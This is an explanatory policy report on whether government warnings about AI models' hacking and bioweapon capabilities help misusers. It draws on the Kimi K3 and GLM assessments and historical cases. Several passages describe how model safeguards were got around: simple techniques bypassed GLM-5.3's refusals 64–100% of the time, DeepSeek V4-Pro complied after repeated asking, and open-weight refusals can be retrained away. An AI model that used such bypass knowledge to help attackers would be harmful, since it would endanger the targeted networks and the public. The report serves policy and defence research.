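# Whether publicizing an AI model's dangerous capabilities advertises them to misusers

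## Official warnings about AI capabilities and the argument against them

A capability warning is a public statement by an official body that an AI model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon, or carry out a long task without human direction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, do much of the testing behind these warnings. Both test released models and have also tested some models before their public release.

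Published findings are useful to defenders, meaning anyone who can reduce the harm, such as a software maker, a bank's security team or a health agency. But they can also be read by misusers, meaning people, groups or states that would use a model to cause harm. An official statement that a named model is unusually good at hacking may lead misusers to choose that model. This is the basis for the objection that governments should keep these findings to themselves. Judging the objection requires knowing what the tests measure, because a finding that a model "can" do something may mean several different things.

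### What the tests measure

An official warning is normally based on a dangerous-capability evaluation, a set of tests of what a model could help someone do or could do by itself. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Many impressive skills don't meet this definition, which comes from CSIS's 2026 *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. Under it, the danger depends on who is using the model.

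Musheno pictures a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the rungs are money, expertise, equipment and access. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs, while a novice has few, and a model can supply some of the missing ones. A good evaluation therefore specifies the harm, the actor and the obstacle that the model might remove. Testers then compare what that actor can do with the model against what it could do with tools already available.

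*Our First Year*, a late 2024 account by Ilott and Leung, AISI's director and chief technology officer, describes three ways of testing models. Automated benchmarks use hundreds of questions to gauge a model's abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a threat work through realistic scenarios with the model at length. In human uplift studies, which resemble randomized trials, volunteers such as novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with AI, and researchers measure whether it helps them. To test hacking, testers can also use a cyber range, a simulated computer network, to see how much of a whole attack the model completes.

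These methods can give quite different impressions of the same danger. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for producing live virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the several stages of the work. A warning based only on the protocol study would sound much graver than one that also included the laboratory trial. Models have improved since, so neither result establishes what current models can do.

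Testing a model's safeguards is separate from evaluating its capabilities. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and a safeguard test measures how hard they are to get around in the version customers use. Safeguards interfere with a capability evaluation because a refusal hides what the model can do. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body.

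A finding that a model can plan an attack may describe a version that ordinary customers can't use. The version on sale might refuse the same request nearly every time, or it might comply after a user spends ten minutes rewording it. Only a test of the safeguards can show which is true, so a warning that reports only the capability result doesn't tell readers how easily a customer could get that help.

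### Closed and open-weight models

How much the safeguards matter depends on how the developer distributes the model. A closed model runs only on computers that the developer controls or has approved, and customers use it through a service. The developer can monitor requests, block some of them, ban accounts, add a filter the day someone discovers a new way to bypass the safeguards, or shut the model off. In June 2026, for example, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic, citing national security, and the company said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

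An open-weight model's parameters, or weights, are files that anyone can download, run and modify, and the developer cannot recall copies once people have downloaded them. The developer may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply. Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they do not affect someone running a private copy. A capability test result for an open-weight model is therefore close to what a determined user can get from it, provided the user has enough computing power, and the largest models need a great deal of it.

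A developer's best chance to limit misuse of an open-weight model is to change what the model can do before releasing the weights. The Chinese company Moonshot did this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training material and practice environments while keeping general coding skills. It said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also holds that open weights can improve security because they let more organizations inspect and repair their own software, including neglected old systems.

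### The two testing bodies in late 2026

The UK government set up AISI after the first international AI safety summit, in 2023, and gave it its present name in February 2025. It evaluated 16 models in its first year and worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous action, safeguards and effects on society. Ilott and Leung say that AISI issues no safety certificates, never endorses a model as safe, and holds back some findings as sensitive. They also mention a government plan to put the institute on a statutory footing.

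Events in September 2026 suggest that AISI's early access to models still depends on consent. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until it had made sure that US systems were secure, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, adds that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had dropped the request, as Reuters noted in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers may therefore share unreleased models with AISI again, but they are not required to.

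The Biden administration created CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order, and the Trump administration renamed it, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It has since been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but this report uses the older abbreviation because most of the literature does. CAISI signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

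CAISI then largely stopped publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put a new executive order on AI into effect. NIST still published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, reports that the center has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

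Much of the American testing is now secret by design. The June order, number 14409, sets up a voluntary, classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating developers are then asked to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before selected "trusted partners" receive them. The administration finalized the testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November it declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing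 Framework* reports.

AISI and CAISI can test a model and report on it, but they are not licensing authorities, and a bad result does not by itself stop a launch. Other parts of a government sometimes can stop one, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed. By July 2026 the administration was also dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). A testing body that cannot stop a launch has influence only through the people it informs, so whom it tells matters a good deal.

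### The argument for silence

The American halt comes close to what the objection recommends, though the reported reasons were different. Gizmodo's account has the pause lasting while officials implement the executive order, and Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, connects it with national security in general. Fear of informing misusers may have played a part. It would be a stretch to treat the halt as a government's endorsement of the argument, which in full runs like this:

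1. From a warning, misusers learn something that they did not know or had not attended to.
2. This changes what they attempt.
3. They can reach the model and use it.
4. The added harm exceeds the harm that the warning prevents.
5. No narrower form of disclosure keeps most of the benefit at less risk.

Therefore officials should stay silent.

The premises about learning, changed plans and access form a chain, and some numbers, invented for the purpose, make it easier to see how. Suppose 1,000 misusers read a warning. One in ten of them learns something new. One in ten of those changes plans because of it, and one in ten of those can actually get the model to help. The warning has then produced one additional capable attacker. In symbols:

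Added harm = N × P(learns) × P(changes plans | learns) × P(can use the model | learns and changes plans) × D

Here N is the number of misusers who read the warning, the upright bar means "given that", and D is the average extra damage that each successful misuser does. Only extra damage counts, so a gang that switches from one capable model to another and does the same damage as before adds nothing to the total.

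The conditions after the bars also matter, because all three premises have to hold for the same people. A novice might learn a lot from a warning but be unable to act on it, while a foreign intelligence service could act on it at once but may have known already. If the readers who learn something are not the ones who can use it, the product is small even though each premise is true of somebody.

Premise 4 should use private reporting as its baseline. Officials who say nothing in public can still tell the developer, who may fix the problem, and NIST describes information-sharing and voluntary product improvements as purposes of CAISI's agreements. The added harm of publicity should therefore be weighed only against the benefits it has beyond those of private reports.

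The last premise covers compromises between a full warning and silence. Officials might leave out details or names (partial disclosure), wait for a set time or event such as a fix (delayed disclosure), or give different audiences different levels of detail (tiered disclosure). As worded, the premise is slightly too weak to support the conclusion. For example, a full warning might prevent 100 units of harm and add 120, while a trimmed version might prevent 30 and add 5. The trimmed version does not keep most of the benefit, so premise 5 still holds, but publishing that version would prevent a net 25 units of harm compared with silence. A defender of silence needs the stronger claim that every narrower form of disclosure does at least as much harm as good.

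Another version of the argument concerns rival developers, who might take a warning as a hint about what is possible and worth copying. The access premise applies differently to them, since they don't need access to the model if they can build one like it.

### Released and imminent models

The argument against official warnings seems weaker once a company has released the model, because anyone, including criminals, can then test it without waiting for a government. They can use an account if the model is closed, or their own machines if it is open-weight. A warning may still add careful measurement and official authority, and it may attract the attention of someone who was not looking, but a curious misuser could have discovered the main point without it.

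An imminent model is one that a developer has finished or nearly finished but not released. Only the company, the official testers and perhaps a few partners have used it, so a warning may be the first news that the capability exists. This makes the premise that misusers learn about the capability from the warning more likely to hold. However, a misuser who reads the warning still has to wait for the launch, steal the model or find a substitute. The launch can give misusers access overnight, after knowledge of the capability has had weeks to spread.

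There is especially little time to warn the developer and the public about an upcoming open-weight model, because the developer can change or withhold the weights only before releasing them. The developer of a closed model can keep tightening its safeguards after launch. Moonshot announced the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by November 4, which left eleven days.

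Some models fall between the two cases. Under the American process, trusted partners can use a model while the public cannot, and the partners' employees may know its abilities well. A warning issued then would repeat what those employees already know, but it would be new to nearly everyone else, including most misusers.

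## What a capability warning tells its readers

How much misusers can learn from a warning depends on what officials put in it. They might publish one sentence saying that a certain model can break into a company network, or twenty pages of scores, prices and test settings. Most of that material helps a misuser choose a model, but little of it, and often none, helps anyone carry out an attack.

### Kinds of information hazard

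The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or lets someone cause it. False information falls outside the definition. If officials exaggerated a model's abilities and misusers flocked to it, the result might be harmful, but it would not be an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. Four of Bostrom's many types bear on capability warnings:

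- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, such as the thought that nuclear fission could power a bomb.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already known. Public debate that dwells on defending against viruses, for example, may suggest to an enemy that viruses make better weapons than explosives do.
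- A signaling hazard comes from what a statement or action reveals about the person behind it. Serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves.

Most capability warnings are attention hazards, since a warning about a dangerous model does not contain any part of the model. Once the model is on the market, an official finding mainly saves misusers from having to try several models. This can still help them. Bostrom points out that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary "faces a vast search task", and anyone who singles out the most potent options shortens the search. He also argues that discussing information that is already public can do further harm by making it more prominent.

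Bostrom argues in the same paper that the best response to an information hazard is in many cases to do nothing, since the benefits of information may far outweigh the harms. He classifies the hazards but doesn't measure how common or serious they are, so calling a warning an attention hazard explains how it could do harm but not how much.

A warning is also an idea hazard when it shows readers that something they had doubted or never considered is possible. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small company network. Rival developers and foreign governments learned from that report that a model could complete the whole attack. They learn much less when AISI reports the same of a fifth or sixth model.

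Besides identifying a capable model, researchers can describe how to use it in an attack. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A misuser can learn from the report which method to use, which model can carry it out and roughly how much it costs. No government body issued the report, but one could easily issue something similar.

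Officials would create a data hazard if they published attack code, details of an unfixed flaw, or the exact wording that gets past a model's safeguards. Nearly any warning also carries some signaling hazard, because readers can guess what officials fear from what they choose to test and publish.

### What a warning can contain

The contents of a warning fall into six groups. The table below separates their use in choosing a model from their use in an attack.

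| What officials publish | How it helps a misuser choose a model | How it helps a misuser attack |
|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists | Suggests that AI is worth trying | Hardly at all |
| How strong it is | Shows whether the model is good enough for the purpose | A little, by showing where the model will need human help |
| How the model ranks against others | Picks out the strongest | Not at all |
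| How weak its safeguards are | Picks out a model that will comply | A lot, if officials include a working bypass |
| What it costs to run | Picks out the cheapest adequate model | A little, in planning how many attempts to make |
| How testers got the result | Shows whether the result holds for the version on sale | Possibly a lot, if misusers can copy prompts or special tools |

Information that only helps a misuser choose between models can add at most the difference in harm between the model they would have used anyway and the one the warning points to. Suppose a gang would do 90 units of damage with its current model and 100 with the top-ranked one. The ranking then adds 10 units, or nothing if the gang would have found the top-ranked model within a week. The limit is much higher for someone who would otherwise not have used AI, and learning that the capability exists may matter more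 to that person than any score.

Findings about safeguards are harder to classify, because they become more useful to misusers as they get more detailed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, covers an earlier Z.ai model in some depth. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, even when testers used a publicly known trick to get around refusals. It never refused when testers gave it ten technical tasks in building software attacks. CAISI concluded that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with hacking "in the absence of overtly malicious framing". A careful reader could take a hint from this about how to phrase a request, but most people who have tried to change a chatbot's answer already know it.

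*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had a commercial reason to publish the comparison. But the finding is a strong recommendation to misusers, because it identifies a model that is good at building attacks and whose safeguards can usually be bypassed.

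Publicizing such a finding matters less for an open-weight model, because its users can remove the refusals anyway and the news only saves them some work. For a closed model, it could give misusers access to capabilities they couldn't otherwise reach, at least until the developer fixes the problem.

Published descriptions of method have been fairly harmless in practice, although they look like the most dangerous group because they come closest to instructions. For GLM-5.2, CAISI names the standard testing software it used, gives its limit of 300 messages per task, and explains which safeguards it had switched off in the American models. Another laboratory could use those details to check the scores. A criminal who copied the set-up would get only a general-purpose harness for running a model, with no attack code and no target.

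### The Kimi K3 assessment

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI is a good test of this sorting because it is short and its timing was awkward. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. NIST published the assessment on July 23. By then misusers could already try the model, and within four days they could expect to have copies that nobody could withdraw.

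The first result is a score of 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The test, introduced in *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), gives the model a version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. The model then has to build the most powerful attack it can. Testers check for 16 achievements, which range from reaching the faulty code, through crashing the program, to running any code the attacker likes. The score is the share of these achievements that the model collects across 41 flaws.

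Kimi K3 achieved full code execution, the highest level, at which an attacker can take over the target, on none of the 41 tasks, so a score of 32% does not mean that one attack in three succeeds. The strongest models did so on an average of 20. Someone who wanted a model to build complete browser attacks would learn to look elsewhere, but someone already set on an open-weight model would learn that Kimi K3 was somewhat better than GLM-5.2 at the early and middle stages of building an attack.

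The second test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the steps begin with scouting and website attacks, continue with stolen passwords and movement between machines, and end with data theft. The later steps are harder. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached 28.5.

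Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. That success may matter more to a misuser than the average, because a misuser can try again. If the true success rate were 10%, seven independent attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and with one success it could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%.

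Repeated attempts would be riskier on a real network, where each failure may set off an alarm. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for tripping alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. The testers also gave the model its first foothold inside the network, which a real attacker has to obtain. AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". That phrase describes a type of victim, but criminals already know that weakly defended companies are easier to rob.

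The two institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to build software attacks or carry out offensive operations during the tests. They did not publish any prompts or say what, if anything, they had to do to make the model comply. A reader learns that the model will probably comply with such requests, which helps in choosing a model, but learns nothing about technique.

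CAISI also put Kimi K3 on a common scale with other models. The scale treats each test task as having a difficulty *d* and each model as having an ability *a*, in the same units, so that:

Chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve that task ten times in eleven. This ranking is the most convenient one in the assessment for comparing models, but it is also the one where Kimi K3's result is least certain. The testers ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and Kimi K3's place on the scale is based on ExploitBench alone.

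None of these lines is a data hazard, and only the completed network attack comes close to being an idea hazard. Four closed models had already completed the same range, two of them in six and seven out of ten attempts respectively, so the new information was that an open-weight model could now do it.

The comparison with American models is also less useful to a misuser than it looks. AISI and CAISI tested those models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off. The results table therefore compares Kimi K3, roughly as anyone could use it, with versions of American models that ordinary customers cannot use. A misuser who chose a model by its rank in the table could get one that refused to help, and might have done better with the weaker Kimi K3.

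Press coverage shows that people could read the same page very differently. Shen (2026) presented the assessment as a challenge to American anxiety about Chinese AI in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Antipov (2026) wrote on a Russian security news site that the supposed "Fable 5 killer" had failed its hacking exam spectacularly, in *17 из 32. «Убийца Fable 5» эпично провалил экзамен на виртуального взломщика*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also led with the gap, but added that Kimi K3 was the new leader among open-weight models and that its safeguards had blocked nothing. TechInformed put the completed attack in its headline. Four articles can't establish what misusers concluded, but a hacker who saw only the Russian headline would have had less reason to try Kimi K3 than before.

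### The missing names

AISI and CAISI do not name the leading American models in the Kimi K3 assessment. They call them only the most capable US models and give their average scores, which Shen and The Decoder report as 76.2% on ExploitBench. Omitting the names should make the assessment a poor advertisement for those models.

CAISI had named some models shortly before, in its report on GLM-5.2, which gave ExploitBench scores of 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. All three scores are well below 76.2%, so the unnamed group probably included a newer model. Different test settings are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since GLM-5.2's score changed only from 21.4% to 24% between the two documents.

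On August 14 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and published its hacking scores. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai also reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and said this beat both American models. Other developers have published similar comparisons. Anthropic, for example, reported that Mythos Preview outperformed every other model evaluated on three tests of building attacks.

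AISI does sometimes name models. On December 1, 2026, it announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Misusers could learn from the announcement which models were strongest. They could also learn not to expect the same performance from an ordinary account, because AISI stated that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

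### AISI's study of open-weight models

AISI's July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, fits the objection better than the Kimi K3 assessment does, because it names and ranks the models, describes their safeguards and gives their prices.

AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks and on long simulated attacks in its cyber ranges. The short tasks ran from ones a data analyst might manage to ones requiring more than ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older, but on the simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. From these comparisons, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

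From the lag, defenders learn roughly how long they have to prepare before misusers can download models as capable as today's closed ones, and a patient misuser learns how long to wait. AISI cautioned that its figure did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By late September, five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had strong abilities for building complete attacks without human help. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and found a somewhat longer lag, also with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model.

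AISI notes briefly that DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards left the tests "largely unimpeded". The model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got around this by asking again a few times. Strictly, an official body published a bypass, but it is one almost anyone would try first.

The prices are the part of the study most useful to someone choosing a model. AISI calculated that a single run on a cyber range, with each model allowed 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), cost about $85 for either Opus model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs within two pairs of models, using tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task to GLM-5.2's $6.12, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 to DeepSeek V4-Pro's 28 cents.

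However, the $1.19 and the $46 are prices per run, and those runs completed only part of the attack. A skilled person would have had to finish it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was by far the cheapest model on the simulated company network, but it got less far than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was not among the leaders when DeepSeek V4-Pro came out. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11 of 32.

The savings would also matter only to some misusers. A gang that hoped to extort a large sum from one company would hardly change its plans to save $84. The price difference might well matter to a gang that wanted to try 1,000 companies, since it would pay $85,000 at the Opus price and $1,190 at DeepSeek's. AISI's per-task figures make it easy to see that the cheaper model is the better buy for simple tasks that both models do reliably.

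### Whether it works as a buyer's guide

Someone shopping for a hacking tool would want to know which products exist, how good they are, what they cost and what restrictions come with them. AISI's study covers all of this for a handful of models, so in that sense it works as a buyer's guide, even though AISI wrote it for policymakers, researchers and defenders.

Someone looking for a model to misuse could already find most of this information. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, which anyone could look up. It did not buy from those developers when it tested the open-weight models, and it warns that real costs may differ. Rankings were public too. In May, two months before the official assessment of Kimi K3, Lee and Brumley had sorted named models by how far they climbed the ExploitBench ladder. Their list included Kimi and GLM models as well as GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Epoch AI,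 a research group that tracks AI progress, takes its ExploitBench results from a public leaderboard.

A misuser with some skill could also compare the models privately. At AISI's prices, ten runs each of the two Opus models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $2,200. The misuser wouldn't need the simulated network, which experts built and a criminal would struggle to reproduce. Trying each model on the intended job would be a better test for that purpose than any benchmark.

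The reply is strong on prices but weaker on the rest. AISI's results on its own tasks and ranges were new, as was its account of how rarely the models refused. A wary reader may suspect marketing when Z.ai publishes a high score for its own model, or rivalry when Anthropic reports that a competitor's safeguards fail. AISI is a government laboratory with no product to sell, so the same result from AISI removes some of that doubt. AISI also gathers in one place what the shopper would otherwise have to collect from price lists, leaderboards and trial accounts. By Bostrom's reasoning, that convenience is a hazard even if all the information was already public.

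A warning that identifies the most capable model soon goes out of date. AISI's study ranked GLM-5.2 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time of testing, but the July 23 assessment of Kimi K3 put another model above it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and CAISI found on September 17 that it had taken the lead, as Fasano and colleagues note. Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, followed in October with deliberately reduced hacking ability. A misuser who relied on the July rankings would have had useful information for a few weeks, and after that would have needed to keep up with the news.

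## Whether misusers learn from warnings and act on them

The first three premises of the argument for silence are that misusers learn something from a warning, change what they attempt because of it, and can get hold of the model and use it. There is little direct evidence on these premises for AI, because people who plan crimes rarely explain where they got the idea. In the best-documented case, which involves biological weapons, a terrorist leader explained in writing where the idea came from.

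### The al-Zawahiri memo

On April 15, 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of its military committee, about biological and chemical weapons. Al-Zawahiri, who had been reading a book on the subject, wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying aloud about how easy they were to make. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, found the message on a computer bought in Kabul after the American invasion.

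Al-Zawahiri's message is about as good as evidence for the first premise could be. He was writing privately to a colleague, had no obvious reason to mislead him, and attributed the idea to the other side's public worrying. He also noted in the same message that other countries had been thinking about biological weapons since before the First World War. The weapons were therefore no secret, and the worrying was an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

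Al-Qaeda also acted on the warnings, on a small scale. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) puts the initial budget at $2,000 to $4,000. In his message, al-Zawahiri recommended finding a specialist as the fastest and cheapest way to start, and al-Qaeda recruited a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate. The recruit collected scientific papers, visited a secure laboratory, apparently in Britain, and drew up a list of equipment, but was unwilling to do the laboratory work.

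Al-Zawahiri dropped the microbiologist in 2000, and the job passed to Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army technician with a bachelor's degree. Sufaat spent several months of 2001 trying to grow anthrax bacteria near Kandahar, according to the US commission on the September 11 attacks. By the end of that year, American and British forces had overrun the site and Malaysia had arrested Sufaat.

According to Leitenberg's reading of the captured documents, al-Qaeda never obtained a disease-causing strain. After several months of early work on a chemical weapon, al-Zawahiri called the work "wasted effort and money". The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which was far richer, had spent four years on two biological agents and failed with both.

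Other accounts credit al-Qaeda with more progress. In 2005 a presidential commission on American intelligence described the program as extensive and well organized, and cited reports that al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of an unnamed "Agent X", probably anthrax. The commission said questions remained about the reliability of those reports, and one of its members advised treating them as skeptically as the earlier claims about Iraq's weapons. An analysis covered by Deccan Herald goes further and concludes that al-Qaeda had built a laboratory and acquired deadly strains before September 2001. Leitenberg's version seems safer to rely on than the commission's, because it rests on documents that others can inspect, while the commission used classified reporting that it doubted itself.

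So the memo proves that public worry can create enough interest to start a program, but not that such interest leads to a weapon. In the formula for added harm, the first two probabilities were high for al-Qaeda but the third was close to zero, so the product was too. But the invasion ended the work early, and nobody can say what another five years would have produced.

Terrorists' interest in biological agents has also rarely led to harm. *Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006) cites a study of 269 claims about the use of such agents in the twentieth century. Only 27 were real cases in which a terrorist organization had possessed, sought, threatened to use or shown interest in them. In five of the 27, the organization used or tried to use an agent, and people were hurt in one of those five.

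### Whether officials' exaggeration was to blame

Leitenberg argues that American officials prompted al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons. In November 1997 the US Secretary of Defense, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on national television and described what the same amount of anthrax could do to Washington. Leitenberg calls the prediction greatly exaggerated and takes al-Zawahiri's remark about "the enemy" to refer to it. His 2004 book *The Problem of Biological Weapons* also includes an allegation that a photograph of Cohen with the bag was found in Afghanistan.

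Leitenberg put the point more strongly in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (2009), saying that "severely overheated discussion" in the United States specifically provoked al-Qaeda's efforts and that American scaremongering would deserve much of the blame for any future attack. He also quotes Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert at the RAND Corporation, as saying, "We invented nuclear terror."

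Al-Qaeda could have heard plenty of talk about bioterrorism. Wright traces how Washington came to accept the idea of a huge bioterrorist threat during the 1990s, despite objections from informed people inside and outside the government. By 1998 officials and experts had been saying for several years that an attack was a matter of "when", not "if".

But the causal claim relies heavily on one sentence in one message, and other explanations are possible. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, later wrote that al-Qaeda became interested after Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Osama bin Laden had declared it a religious duty to acquire weapons of mass destruction in 1998, months before the memo. The analysis in Deccan Herald describes a deliberate pursuit over 15 years to serve a strategic goal, so it seems unlikely that the group got the idea from television. These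 explanations could all be partly true, because al-Qaeda may already have wanted such a weapon and still have learned from its enemies which one to try first.

The warnings al-Qaeda overheard were also partly false. They repeated the concern that these weapons could be "produced simply with easily available materials", but al-Qaeda's own experience suggests otherwise. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so the most famous example of a warning that backfired is largely a case of misinformation instead. Officials who exaggerate make a weapon look deadlier and easier to produce than it is, and both qualities attract a misuser who is weighing up the options. An accurate test report, such as the Kimi K3 assessment, also records what a model fails to do, which can make the model less attractive to misusers.

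Al-Qaeda's case differs from AI in a way that favors the objection. Al-Qaeda had to build what it had heard about, which was most of the difficulty. Someone who hears that an AI model is good at hacking may be able to start using it the same evening.

### The Mythos group

The closest AI counterpart to the memo involves Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a small group in a private online forum gained access that same day and went on using the model regularly. If publicity does attract unauthorized users, this looks like a very fast example.

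The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group built simple websites to try the model out and carried out no cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating, and there was no sign that the access had spread beyond an outside contractor's systems. The account of harmless use comes from a source whom Bloomberg didn't name and who had reason to sound harmless. Still, the available evidence suggests that the group used the model without permission but not to cause harm.

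The announcement is also only one of several possible reasons for the break-in. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group could reportedly use other unreleased Anthropic models too, so its interest was not limited to Mythos. Mythos was also already publicly known, because Anthropic had earlier left details of it in a publicly accessible database and Fortune had written about them.

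The timing of the break-in counts against the advertisement theory. People who first heard of Mythos from the announcement, and had no inside connection, would have been very unlikely to get in within hours. A group that was already interested in unreleased models and included a contractor could have managed it. The group may still have learned from the announcement that the model was now in use outside the company, and decided to try that day. If so, the announcement mainly affected when they broke in.

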